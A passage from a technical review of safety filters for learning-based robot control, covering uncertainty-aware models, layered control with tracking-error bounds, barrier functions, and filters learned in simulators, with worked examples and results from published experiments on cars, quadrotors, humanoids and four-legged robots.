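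The absence of violations in 100,000 steps is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the filter was active in 90 episodes. Even if these were independent, 90 safe episodes would be compatible with a failure in roughly one episode in 30. The experiments departed from the theorem in several ways, and later researchers have worked on each of these departures.

### Networks that agree and are wrong

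The theorem requires a calibrated model. Gaussian processes satisfy this requirement under the RKHS-norm assumption that Koller and colleagues make, but Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause had already noted that neural networks are generally not calibrated. Five networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty is then low where its prediction is wrong. Recalibrating the networks on held-out data corrects how often their intervals contain the true value on similar data, but the theorem requires the intervals to contain it at every state and input.

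Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, tested ensemble disagreement as an error bound. They took five networks, allowed errors of up to three standard deviations and computed the safe set on a grid, where they could compare it with the true one. With 300 training samples from a simulated pendulum, the computed set lay entirely inside the true set. The set computed from the networks' average alone included unsafe states.

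Conformal prediction was also tried. It measures a model's errors on held-out data and uses a high quantile of them as the bound, which gives a statistical guarantee if new cases resemble the held-out ones. But the largest errors determined the bound's width, which was the same at every state, and no safe set remained.

In a hardware test, Wang and colleagues compared the ensemble with a hand-written model. A small wheeled robot carrying a load had to stay inside a rectangle while its controller drove straight ahead. The robot left the rectangle with a filter using the usual three-variable car model, but stayed inside with a filter using the ensemble. This is encouraging for learned models, but each filter was run only once, and Wang and colleagues concede that ensemble disagreement may not reflect the real errors.

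An alternative is to keep the machine away from places where the networks disagree. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show why this may be necessary. They trained a model on images of a simulated car that never entered one of the two forbidden areas. When they used the model to simulate the car driving in, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A backup policy trained in such a model would learn to treat the area as harmless.

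Their filter treats high disagreement as a failure in itself, so the backup policy learns to avoid unfamiliar situations as well as known dangers. Conformal prediction sets the disagreement threshold. It guarantees a limit on how often the filter mistakes familiar situations for unfamiliar ones, but not on how often the filter misses unfamiliar ones. The filter worked in simulation and on a real robot arm.

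### An adversary that is too weak

The theorem also assumes that training finds the best backup policy and the worst plausible model. One of the training methods comes from *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curi, Bogunovic and Krause, 2021), which states that finding a robust policy is generally hard even when the true model is known. Its analysis assumes that the problem can be solved.

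A mediocre backup policy makes W too high, which mostly makes the filter more cautious than necessary, but a weak adversary makes W too low, so the filter approves inputs it should block.

Training two opponents at once can also cycle without converging, as each keeps adapting to the other's latest change. In *MAGICS*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) address this by letting the adversary learn faster than the controller and by making the cost estimate account for how both will respond. They prove that training converges, but only to a local solution, which neither side can improve on with small changes. A quite different adversary might still do more harm. On a real four-legged robot, the resulting controller withstood tugging forces better than one trained without an adversary.

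Two of the researchers behind the original filter took another route. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Sensitive Inhibitory Control for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the adversary and sample models from a probability distribution. They replace the worst case with a risk measure that gives extra weight to high costs:

R(C) = (1/κ) ln E[exp(κC)]

For small κ this is close to the ordinary average, and as κ grows it approaches the worst case. If R of the next cost is at most θ throughout the region below θ_max, the chance of leaving that region in one step is at most

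exp(−κ(θ_max − θ))

This is much easier to compute than the layered bound. Risk builds up quickly over a run. If the chance of staying in the region is 99.9% at each step, it is 90% over 100 steps and only 37% over 1,000. To reach 95% over 1,000 steps, κ(θ_max − θ) has to be about 9.9, but if κ is too large, no input passes the check. Multiplying the chances also assumes that errors at different steps are independent, as the normal-distribution update does.

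Lederer and colleagues tested the filter on Half-Cheetah with an uncertain body mass. As expected, a larger κ or a lower θ reduced both violations and reward. With the loosest settings, the filter allowed about as many violations as an unfiltered controller, although the robot exceeded the speed limit by less. The filter here treated the constraint as a penalty instead of a strict condition, so the results provide little evidence on whether the probability bound holds.

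Wendl and colleagues also avoid the search for a worst model, by adding a penalty for uncertainty to the cost.

### Setting the threshold from data

The threshold θ follows in principle from the desired K and δ, but Curi and colleagues treat it as a tuning parameter, with lower values making the filter safer and more restrictive. They may prefer this because the limit from the proof could leave the machine very little room, as the example with the shrinking distance suggests.

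*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses conformal prediction to set the threshold for switching to the backup policy. Each filter learns a backup policy and a safety value that is positive in safe states. To calibrate a filter, they run its backup policy from 10,000 sampled states and compare the safety value it achieves with the value the network predicted. They then subtract a high quantile of the overestimates from the predicted value, and the filter switches to the backup policy when the result is no longer positive.

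The method was tested on a simulated car that had to overtake one vehicle while another approached. The unfiltered controller, which made no attempt to avoid the other vehicles, crashed or left the road in 46% of 50 runs. Five filters that differed only in the random start of their training failed in between 2% and 22% of runs. A combination of all five, which followed whichever backup policy looked safest at each step, failed in 4%.

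The filter with the largest correction performed worst of the five. It handed over so early that its backup policy had to act in situations that were rare in its training. Extra caution can therefore make a learned filter less safe, which doesn't happen with an exact safe set. Changing the threshold also changes which states the car visits, which breaks the threshold's guarantee. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge this and add a second check on fresh runs of the finished filter. If k out of N runs fail, the next run is safe with probability at least (N − k)/(N + 1). This bound applies to the simulator used for the runs, but doesn't account for differences between the simulator and a real car.

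Huriot and colleagues adjust the threshold during operation instead. After each step, their filter compares the predicted safety value with the one it computes from the new observation, and it becomes stricter if the predictions have been too optimistic too often. Over a long run, this limits the share of overoptimistic predictions to a chosen level. But the filter measures its errors against its own learned safety values, so a network that is consistently wrong about what is dangerous would not trigger the correction.

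### Collecting the first data safely

The filter needs a model learned from data before it can operate. In Curi and colleagues' experiments, a random policy collected this data for the first ten episodes. That policy happened to be safe from the given starting states, but the theorem doesn't cover this phase, and random inputs would hardly be acceptable on a real aircraft.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) makes this hidden requirement an explicit assumption. Its algorithm starts with at least one policy known to keep the expected cost within the budget, which may come from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. It then explores with policies that stay within the budget under every plausible model, and more policies qualify as data accumulate. The safety proof applies to Gaussian processes and, with suitable calibration, to other models. Wendl and colleagues also start from a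 policy that is already safe. For a machine like the aircraft, which has no obvious safe fallback, this brings back part of the original problem, because someone has to supply a safe policy before learning can begin.

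## Proving safety on a reduced model and bounding the tracking error

A constraint usually involves only a few of a machine's variables. Whether a quadrotor hits a wall depends on its position, even though tilt, rotation rates and rotor speeds determine how that position changes. In layered control, an upper layer therefore plans or filters motion on a reduced model, which may contain little more than position. A lower layer, the tracking controller, drives the full machine along the upper layer's path. If the machine never strays more than 20 cm from that path, it is enough to prove that the path stays more than 20 cm from every obstacle.

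The walking robot of Borquez and colleagues already worked roughly this way, with an allowance of 0.5 m/s for whatever its four-variable model left out. Layered control aims to derive such an allowance from a fuller model of the machine. The calculation can take a day, but it doesn't depend on the task or the obstacles, so engineers do it only once, before the machine starts. A new obstacle then only requires a new plan on the reduced model, which can take milliseconds.

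### A game between the planner and the machine

*FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017), short for "Fast and Safe Tracking", introduced the best-known method of this kind. The longer *FaSTrack* paper (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021) extended it to more pairs of models and to error bounds that grow with time.

The method uses two models. The planning model has a state p and an input u_p, and might be a point that moves at up to 0.5 m/s and can turn or stop instantly. The tracking model has a state s, an input u_s and a disturbance d, and describes the machine in more detail:

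dp/dt = f_p(p, u_p)

ds/dt = f_s(s, u_s, d)

Only the difference between the two matters. The relative state r contains the machine's position as seen from the planning point, along with the variables that the planning model lacks, such as tilt. Let l(r) be the tracking error, for example the squared distance between the machine and the point. Before the machine starts, a computer solves a pursuit game of the Hamilton-Jacobi kind:

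V(r) = max over u_p and d, min over u_s, of the largest l(r(t)) for t ≥ 0

The analysis assumes that the machine follows the planning point as closely as it can, while the point's motion and the wind both act to maximize the distance between them. Real planners don't choose paths to maximize this distance, but the assumption makes the result valid for every path a planner could choose. Herbert and Chen's team could therefore allow any planner, including a neural network.

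If V settles down as the game gets longer, it has a smallest value V_min. The states with V(r) ≤ V_min form the tracking error bound, and a machine that starts in this set can stay there indefinitely. At run time the system repeats four steps:

- Detect obstacles and enlarge them by the tracking error bound.
- Plan the next movement of the point among the enlarged obstacles.
- Compare the machine's state with the planned one.
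- Let any tracking controller act while the machine is well within the bound, and switch to the solution of the game near its edge.

This works only if the sensors have enough range. If the planning point can stop instantly, the range must be at least the tracking error bound plus the distance the point covers in one planning step.

Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models in simulation:

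| Tracking model | Planning model | Error bound | Error in simulation | Time to solve the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 variables | Car at constant speed, 3 variables | 0.065 | below 0.05 | 23 hours |
| Quadrotor, 10 variables | Point with limited speed, 3 variables | 0.9 m | below 0.9 m | 12 hours |
| Quadrotor, 8 variables | Point with limited acceleration, 4 variables | 1.11 m or more | below 0.45 m | 30 hours |

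(The car example has no stated unit of length. The planned speed was 0.1 units per second.)

The 10-variable quadrotor stayed within the bound even in the worst wind that its model allowed. Both quadrotor models split into parts with at most four variables, as in the earlier decomposition work, and Chen and colleagues consider five variables the limit for solving the game on a grid. Grid size therefore still limits the method, but the grid now covers the relative state instead of the machine's surroundings, so the computer has to solve the game only once.

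For the 8-variable quadrotor, V did not converge, because the planning point could keep accelerating away. The bound therefore grows with time, and the planner enlarges obstacles more for later parts of each plan. With this time-varying bound, the quadrotor reached its goal in 13.4 seconds, compared with 14.6 seconds when the planner used the largest bound throughout.

### A corridor that the bound closes

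The bounds in the table are large. A quadrotor that may be 0.9 m off its path in either direction can't safely fly through an ordinary doorway.

A simple case shows where such numbers come from. Suppose the planning point moves along a line at speed w and can reverse instantly, while the robot can accelerate at up to A. The point does the most harm by running in one direction until the robot has matched its speed and then reversing. The relative speed is now 2w, and the robot needs a time of 2w/A to match the new velocity. In that time their relative position changes by 2w²/A. The best pursuer therefore trails the point by w²/A, so that a reversal puts it only w²/A ahead. The tracking error bound is

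w²/A

With a planned speed of up to 0.6 m/s in each direction and an acceleration of 1.2 m/s², the bound is 0.3 m.

Suppose this robot is 0.5 m wide and reaches a corridor 1 m wide. In the middle of the corridor, it has 0.25 m of clearance on each side. FaSTrack moves each wall inwards by 0.3 m, which leaves a gap of 0.4 m, so the planner treats the corridor as blocked.

The robot could in fact drive through. It would be 0.3 m off to one side only if the plan moved sideways at 0.6 m/s and then reversed, which driving down a corridor doesn't require. An engineer can limit the planning point to 0.5 m/s, which lowers the bound to 0.21 m and lets the robot fit with 4 cm to spare, but the robot then has to drive more slowly.

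### Precomputed manoeuvres

In *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018) call this approach potentially "excessively conservative" because it bounds the error for too many paths. Their alternative, reachability-based trajectory design, allows only a family of manoeuvres that an engineer chooses in advance. Each manoeuvre is described by a few parameters k, which stay fixed while the robot carries it out. For their two-wheeled Segway robot, k consists of a speed and a turning rate, so every planned path is an arc.

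The tracking error now only has to cover these manoeuvres. Kousik and colleagues describe it with a function g, whose integral over time limits how far the robot can be from its planned position. Adding the error to the planning model gives

dζ/dt = f(t, ζ, k) + g(t, ζ, k) · d(t)

where ζ is the planned state and each component of d can take any value between −1 and 1. From this equation a computer works out the forward reachable set, which contains every position the robot could reach with each k. This happens before the robot starts. At run time, each point on an obstacle rules out the values of k that could bring the robot there, and an optimiser picks the best of the remaining ones.

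Every plan is also long enough for the robot to brake to a stop inside the same reachable set. If the optimiser doesn't find a new safe manoeuvre in time, the robot brakes. As in a predictive safety filter, the robot therefore always has a safe option if its first plan is safe and the obstacles don't move.

In the corridor, the planner would look up the error for driving straight ahead, which might be only a few centimetres, so the robot could still pass through. However, the planner has fewer movements to choose from. If avoiding an obstacle takes a manoeuvre outside the family, the robot can only stop.

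Kousik and colleagues tested the method in thousands of simulations and dozens of runs on real robots without a collision. The Segway drove among randomly placed boxes at up to 1.25 m/s and made a new plan every half second. A small car drove at up to 1.5 m/s on a mock road. Computing the reachable sets for the car's seven-variable model took so much memory that the team had to split the model into parts. A coarse approximation used 504 GB, and a finer one failed on a computer with 3.5 TB. Because the tracking error depends on how the car is moving at the start of a manoeuvre, they also computed 42 sets for different starting speeds, steering angles and headings.

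Later work extended the method to faster machines. *Guaranteed Safe Reachability-based Trajectory Design for a High-Fidelity Model* (2019) applied it to a simulated passenger car, with detailed models of the engine, chassis and tyres, at up to 15 m/s on a two-lane road. *Technical Report* (2019), a study of quadrotors, added the tracking error at run time, so that the allowance for error matches the vehicle's speed and acceleration at the start of each plan.

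Reachability-based trajectory design is a planner that accepts any cost function, so an engineer could turn it into a safety filter by having it choose the safe manoeuvre closest to the one a learned planner proposes.

### Barrier functions on the reduced model

A control barrier function offers a way to filter commands on a reduced model without planning a path. Let x be the full state of the machine and z = Π(x) the reduced state, where the projection Π keeps only the variables that matter for the constraints. The filter works on a simple model with input ν:

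dz/dt = f(z) + g(z)ν

For a robot arm, z might be the joint angles and ν the joint velocities. The learned controller proposes a ν, and the filter changes it as little as possible to keep a barrier function h(z) from falling too fast. A tracking law u = K(x, ν) then converts the filtered velocities into motor torques.

The arm doesn't reach the commanded velocities exactly. Heavy links lag behind, joints rub and gravity pulls. All of this goes into a leftover mismatch d, so that the reduced state really follows

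dz/dt = f(z) + g(z)ν + d

The filter makes room for the mismatch with an extra term in the barrier condition:

∇h · (f(z) + g(z)ν) ≥ −αh + (1/ε)‖∇h‖²

Here α is a positive number, and a smaller ε gives a larger safety margin. If the mismatch never exceeds a size D, it can lower dh/dt by at most ‖∇h‖D. Completing the square shows that the margin makes up for all of this except at most εD²/4:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − εD²/4

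So if h starts above −εD²/(4α), it never falls below that value. Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. The machine may leave the original safe set, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the mismatch does. To satisfy the original constraints, an engineer has to design for constraints that are tighter by that amount.

For a robot hand h metres from a wall, with α = 2 per second, a filter without a margin allows an approach speed of up to 2h m/s. If the hand can move towards the wall up to 0.2 m/s faster than commanded, the filter only guarantees h ≥ −0.1 m, so the hand can hit the wall. Setting ε = 5 lowers the allowed speed to 2h − 0.2 m/s, which keeps the hand from passing the wall even with the worst mismatch. However, the margin also makes a hand that follows its commands perfectly stop 10 cm short of the wall.

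### When the certificate carries over

A constant allowance for the mismatch ignores the fact that a good tracking controller keeps reducing it. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms*, give a condition under which the original constraints hold exactly. Let e be the difference between the machine's actual velocity and the filtered command. The tracking controller must come with a function V(x) that is at least ρ‖e‖² and decays at a rate λ:

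dV/dt ≤ −λV

With a suitable margin in the filter, tracking errors can then speed up the fall of h only by an amount proportional to V:

dh/dt ≥ −αh − γV

Now combine the two into H = (λ − α)h − γV. Inserting both inequalities gives dH/dt ≥ −αH, so H stays non-negative if it starts that way. Since V is never negative, h stays non-negative too. The full machine is therefore safe if λ > α and, at the start,

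(λ − α)h ≥ γV

The tracking controller must correct errors faster than the filter lets the machine approach the boundary, and a machine that starts closer to the boundary must start with a smaller error. With α = 2, λ = 6, ρ = γ = 1 and V = e², a machine 25 cm from a wall may start with a velocity error of up to 1 m/s. At 1 cm, the limit is 0.2 m/s.

Earlier research had established this result, and Ames and colleagues show that it is a special case of a general rule for combining layers. They formulate the rule in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them, and generalise barrier functions to barrier morphisms. Certificates for two layers combine into one for the whole system if they agree on the signals the layers share and if, in every state, at least one input satisfies both certificates at once.

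The rule gives engineers a clear list of conditions, which they must still prove. Ames and colleagues include no experiment and assume that V exists. This assumption is demanding because it requires the tracking error to converge to zero. A steady wind or an unexpected load can leave a permanent error, which the input-to-state version tolerates.

Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano (2026), in *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety*, address another common reason for reducing a model, which is that some variables change much faster than the rest. The current in an electric motor settles long before the arm has moved far. They split the machine into slow variables x and fast variables z:

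dx/dt = f(x, z, u)

τ dz/dt = g(z, x, u)

When τ is small, z changes quickly. The reduced model assumes that z is always at its resting value for the current x and u. Di Gregorio and colleagues require that z approach this value exponentially and that the controller satisfy the barrier condition on the reduced model with a margin η. They prove that the full system then stays safe from a certain set of starting states if τ is below some threshold. This set grows as τ shrinks and approaches the whole safe set of the reduced model. The further z starts from its resting value, the further x must start from the boundary of the safe set.

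For a small example with one slow and one fast variable, the proof gives a threshold of 0.101. Di Gregorio and colleagues also simulated a two-joint arm among five obstacles, with a filter that ignored the motors' electrical behaviour. They varied the motors' inductance so that the time constant of the currents ranged from about 2 to 58 milliseconds. The arm violated its constraints only when the currents responded too slowly.

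In another test, they treat the filter's own solver as the fast part of the system. The solver improved its answer continuously while a simulated six-joint industrial arm moved, and the arm still avoided the obstacles.

The theorem covers only neglected dynamics that are fast and settle by themselves. If the brakes are weak, the reduced model stays wrong however quickly the neglected variables settle. Only the margin η can compensate for this kind of error, and only if the error is small.

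### A humanoid with 33 joints

The most demanding hardware test of the barrier version so far comes from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*. Their robot, TOCABI, is 1.8 m tall, weighs about 100 kg and has 33 joints. Its controller has three layers:

- A motion layer turns tasks, such as following an operator's hands, into joint velocities.
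- A safety filter adjusts these velocities to respect joint limits, avoid collisions with obstacles or the robot's own body, and keep the arms from overreaching.
- A torque layer uses a model of the whole body to follow the filtered velocities while keeping the feet planted.

In the filter's reduced model, each joint moves at the commanded velocity plus a mismatch, so the model contains no masses or forces. This makes the filter fast enough to run 2,000 times a second.

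In simulation, Lee and colleagues made every part of the robot 20% heavier than in the controller's model and commanded hand movements that would hit the torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 cm into the torso. A barrier filter without the extra margin let through about half of the collisions at every α they tried. With the margin set by ε = 10, the filter prevented all collisions for α up to 30. At higher values of α, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned.

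On the real robot, which weighed 102 kg instead of the 96 kg in its model, an operator moved paper cups past a box. With ε = 30, the operator steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter kept it clear each time. With ε = 50, the hand broke the limit in all three attempts, by up to 8 cm. (The limit applies to spheres around the hand and the box, so a violation doesn't necessarily mean contact.)

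There were only seven attempts, but the robot and its tracking controller were the same in both settings, so the results show that the margin matters, though not that a particular margin is sufficient. Lee and colleagues followed a guideline of starting with small values of ε and α and raising them until the robot performs well enough, rather than deriving ε from a measured limit on the mismatch.

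Safety also depends on the layer that calculates whole-body torques, which the filter doesn't check. In a one-leg balancing test, the robot fell when Lee and colleagues switched off this calculation and left only the feedback at each joint. They add that uneven ground or unexpected friction could still make the robot fall.

### Whether the tracking bound can be trusted

The main objection to layered control is that the tracking bound also comes from a model. FaSTrack computes it on the tracking model, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume this model represents the machine perfectly. Kousik and colleagues fitted g to errors from simulations of a more detailed model with sampled starting conditions. The barrier theorems require a limit on the mismatch or a decay rate. In each case, the proof depends on an accurate statement about the full machine, even though the reduced model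 no longer has to be accurate.

One reply is that the tracking model can include its own errors as disturbances. In the corridor example, suppose worn motors could reduce the robot's acceleration from 1.2 to 1 m/s². Solving the game with the lower value raises the bound from 0.3 to 0.36 m, and the guarantee then covers worn motors. This works for any error that an engineer has thought of and can limit, but the guarantee still depends on whether the model includes every error that matters.

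Feedback makes the bound less sensitive to errors in the full model. A filter that predicts a long braking manoeuvre with the wrong deceleration accumulates error over the whole stop. A tracking controller measures and corrects the deviation at every step, so a moderately wrong mass usually leads to a moderately larger tracking error. The simulations of Chen and colleagues also had some margin, because their planners did not act to maximize the tracking error. However, the humanoid with ε = 50 still exceeded its limit with feedback 2,000 times a second.

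Engineers can measure tracking error directly by driving a robot around an empty hall and recording how far it strays from its planned path. This is much easier than checking a detailed model at every combination of its variables. Kousik and colleagues recommend checking the tracking error function g against the actual robot and enlarging it where necessary. In their hardware runs, they also enlarged every obstacle by 10 cm in each direction to cover errors in the robot's estimate of its own position.

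Such measurements suit precomputed manoeuvres better than they suit FaSTrack, because a test can cover a two-parameter family of arcs fairly densely but can't include every path that an evading planner might take. Even for the arcs, the largest measured error is only a lower bound on the largest possible error, and it applies to the floor, load and battery charge on the day of the test.

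## Learning the filter in a detailed simulator

Layered control needs a detailed model of the machine anyway. For many robots, the manufacturer supplies one, and a physics engine can run it faster than real time. Some researchers therefore drop the reduced model and learn the safety function from the detailed simulator.

*Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) argues for learning the filter in a detailed simulator for legged robots. An accurate model of such a robot has 30 to 50 state variables, far too many to compute a filter on a grid. Earlier filters for legged robots used reduced models that are accurate only in a limited region, such as near a steady walking gait. A hard shove or uneven ground can take the robot out of that region, so the filter's predictions fail when the robot is most likely to fall over.

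Some tasks have no simple model to start from. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag without spilling its contents. A camera shows a spill clearly, but nobody has a short list of numbers that describes the bag's state.

### Reachability as a learning problem

To learn the safety function V without equations, researchers use a function of the state and the input. Q(x, u) is the smallest margin l that the machine will have if it applies u now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. Leaving out disturbances, it satisfies

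Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

where x′ is the next state. The worst margin occurs either now or later, so Q is the smaller of the two. The simulator only has to supply x′ and the margin. It can model feet hitting the ground or anything else that would make the equations intractable.

Unfortunately, this equation also has wrong solutions. A network that returns the same very low number for every state and input satisfies it too. Learning algorithms therefore use the discounted safety Bellman equation:

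Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u′ of Q(x′, u′) }

Because the discount γ is slightly below 1, each update shrinks the difference between any two guesses by at least the factor γ, so there is only one solution. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists results from learned safety functions with up to 112 state variables, most of them lidar readings.

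The discount has a cost, which the braking car shows. At 10 m/s and 9.5 m from the obstacle, the car is half a metre too close to stop, so the true value is −0.5. Suppose the network already has the correct value of −0.5 for the next state under full braking. With γ = 0.99, the update for the present state gives

0.01 × 9.5 + 0.99 × (−0.5) = −0.40

The value has risen slightly because the present margin of 9.5 m gets 1% of the weight. The same effect occurs at each of the 20 steps of the stop, and after repeated updates the value settles at about +0.19. The network would then label as safe a car that is certain to crash. With γ = 0.999 the value settles at about −0.43, which has the right sign.

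The error is always in this direction, because the present margin is never smaller than the smallest margin from now on. One remedy is to raise γ during training. *Deep QP Safety Filter* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a continuous-time version of the equation and raises the discount per step from about 0.90 to 0.9999. Another remedy is to require Q to exceed some positive number before the filter accepts an input.

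The best u′ is also hard to find because a robot with 12 motors has too many possible inputs to try. A second network learns to choose the input with the highest Q. This network is the backup policy, so training produces both parts of a filter at once.

### Training on the equation itself

When engineers do have equations, a network can learn V from them directly. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) starts from the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs inequality that a grid solver works through point by point. It samples random states and times, inserts the network's V into the inequality, and trains the network to bring the result closer to zero. A second loss term makes V match the margin l at the end of the game, since a constant V could otherwise satisfy the inequality here too.

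The residual contains the slopes of V, so the network has to approximate the slopes accurately as well as the values. Common networks are piecewise linear, so their slopes jump where the pieces meet. Bansal and Tomlin used sine functions inside the network instead. On a three-variable chase between two vehicles, their unsafe set differed from a grid solution by 0.43% in volume. Networks with other standard functions had errors roughly ten or more times as large as the sine network's when compared with the analytical solution.

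Training took 16 hours for this three-variable problem, 20 hours for a nine-variable chase, and 25 hours for a ten-variable problem in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle. In the chase, one pursuer tries to make two evaders collide with it or with each other. Safety functions computed for each pair of vehicles missed starting positions from which the pursuer could force the evaders to collide with each other, but the nine-variable function found them.

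DeepReach shows that a network can come close to the exact answer in cases where researchers can check it. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that the network will inevitably make errors, which make it hard to guarantee safety.

### Trusting the value or simulating the backup policy

A filter can use a learned safety function in two ways. The first, a value-based filter, accepts the proposed input u_L if Q(x, u_L) is above a threshold and otherwise switches to the backup policy. This takes one network evaluation, but an error in Q directly affects the decision.

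A rollout-based filter applies u_L for one step in the simulator, then lets the backup policy take over. It accepts u_L only if the simulated machine reaches a known safe set without a violation. For a legged robot, that set might be a stable stance.

The rollout can be right even when the learned value is wrong, because each accepted run shows a safe way to continue. Suppose Q wrongly indicates that the car can still stop from 9.5 m. The value-based filter lets the car coast. In the rollout, the car coasts for one step, brakes and hits the obstacle, so the rollout-based filter brakes immediately.

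A poor backup policy mainly makes a rollout filter too cautious. If the policy brakes at only 3 m/s², the simulated car needs 16.7 m to stop, and the filter intervenes earlier than necessary. The safety argument is the same as for the predictive safety filter, except that a learned policy replaces the search for a plan. Both arguments hold only if the model is accurate and the final set is safe.

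Requiring the rollout to reach a safe set is important. In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues compared their filter, which has this requirement, with one that only checked whether the rollout avoided failure until the end of the horizon. With a horizon of 10 steps, their filter still prevented every failure, though it intervened more often. With short horizons, the weaker check led to more failures than having no filter, because it did not detect falls just beyond the horizon.

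Disturbances complicate the argument because one rollout covers only one sequence of them. *ISAACS*, a method from 2023, trains the backup policy against a second network that picks the worst disturbance within a bound. A rollout filter can then compute a region around the simulated path that contains the machine under every permitted disturbance. The *ISAACS poster* reports no violations with this filter on a simulated car with five state variables. But the filter overrides the learned controller far more often than a filter that uses an exact grid solution.

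Nguyen and colleagues chose a compromise that they call a gameplay filter. It simulates a single run in which the learned adversary attacks throughout. If the adversary is the worst possible one, a system that survives this run would survive any disturbance within the bound.

### Pulling on four-legged robots

Nguyen and colleagues built such a filter for two real four-legged robots, using a model with 36 state variables and 12 motor inputs. In training, the adversary could push the body with up to 50 N, and the robot failed if any part other than its feet touched the ground. In tests, the first robot had to walk to a goal while people tugged at it, or cross irregular ground that had not appeared in training.

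| | Gameplay filter | Value-based filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without a fall, tugging | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Runs without a fall, irregular ground | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Time to goal, irregular ground | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

(The times are averages over the runs without a fall.)

These results support using the rollout, although it more than doubled the time the robot needed on irregular ground. Nguyen and colleagues warn against fine comparisons, because people can't repeat the same tug exactly. In the runs where the gameplay filter failed, the peak force was always above the 50 N limit, but in one run it was only 52.7 N.

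On the second robot, the filter prevented a fall in 8 of 10 runs. The manufacturer's walking controller prevented a fall in 7 of 10, so here the filter had no clear advantage over a good conventional controller.

The team also tested how much the adversary contributes. A control network trained against it withstood pulls of 100 to 150 N, depending on the direction, while a network trained with random disturbances withstood 43 to 72 N. Random pushes rarely happen to be the worst ones, especially when a push can vary in many ways. (Simply holding a fixed stance withstood 140 to 174 N, but that only helps a robot that is already standing.)

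In simulation, Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary specifically to defeat the finished gameplay filter, using forces from the same permitted range. The filter prevented failure in only 3% of runs against this adversary, compared with 84% to 89% under random forces. The value-based filter prevented failure in 10% of runs against the same adversary. The adversary inside the gameplay filter was therefore far from the worst possible one, and a high score under random forces is weak evidence of robustness.

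Better training may narrow this gap. The controller that Wang and colleagues trained with MAGICS kept a robot of the second type upright through 25 seconds of tugging that peaked above 120 N. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) extends learned filters to tasks where stopping is not the goal. Its four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap, land and stay upright under simulated forces of up to 30 N. A filter trained only to avoid failure rarely let the robot complete the jump, and one trained to reach the far side often let it fall after landing. A filter trained on the whole sequence succeeded significantly more often in 1,000 simulated attempts. The robot also jumped the gap in hardware tests.

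### Correcting commands without a model

To avoid the jerks of a switching filter, Deep QP Safety Filter learns a smoother one from recorded transitions alone. One network estimates V. Kim and Kim assume that the input enters the machine's equations linearly, as motor forces usually do, so the rate of change of V has the form

dV/dt = a(x) · u + b(x)

A second network learns a and b. The filter then applies the input closest to u_L that satisfies

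a(x) · u + b(x) ≥ −αV(x)

This is the control barrier condition, but nobody had to design the barrier function. Finding the input means solving a quadratic program, the "QP" in the name. Kim and Kim prove that each network's updates converge while the other network stays fixed, though in practice both networks change slowly at the same time.

In simulation, the learned V closely matched the exact one on a system with two state variables. On a simulated double pendulum and a simulated one-legged hopping robot, reinforcement learning with the filter failed much less often during training than the alternatives and earned higher rewards. A switching filter built from the same networks did worse.

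After training, Kim and Kim called the filter a million times on each system and counted how often no input satisfied the condition. This never happened on three of the systems, but it happened in 0.2343% of calls on the hopping robot, whose equations change abruptly when its foot touches the ground. When no input satisfies the condition, the filter applies the input that raises V fastest. Early training should be done in a simulator because the untrained networks find the boundary partly by crossing it.

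*FAITH* removes the optimisation at run time as well. A third network takes the state and the proposed input u_L and returns a corrected input v. It learns to minimise

‖v − u_L‖² + λ max{ 0, δ − Q(x, v) }

The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises inputs whose Q is below a margin δ. If no input is safe, the formula favours the least harmful one, so the filter always has a command to send. The balance between the two terms depends on λ. On a simple test system, 99.99% of runs from safe starting states stayed within the limits with half the usual λ, but only 0.01% did with a quarter of it.

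The main test used a simulated humanoid with 29 joints that had to stay out of an area reserved for people. Falling over was allowed. In one task the robot walked, and in the other it was also pushed at the start. The comparison included a barrier filter based on a very simple model, in which the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Each entry comes from 4,096 runs.

| | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: reward |
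|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simple model, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple model, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| Learned filter | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

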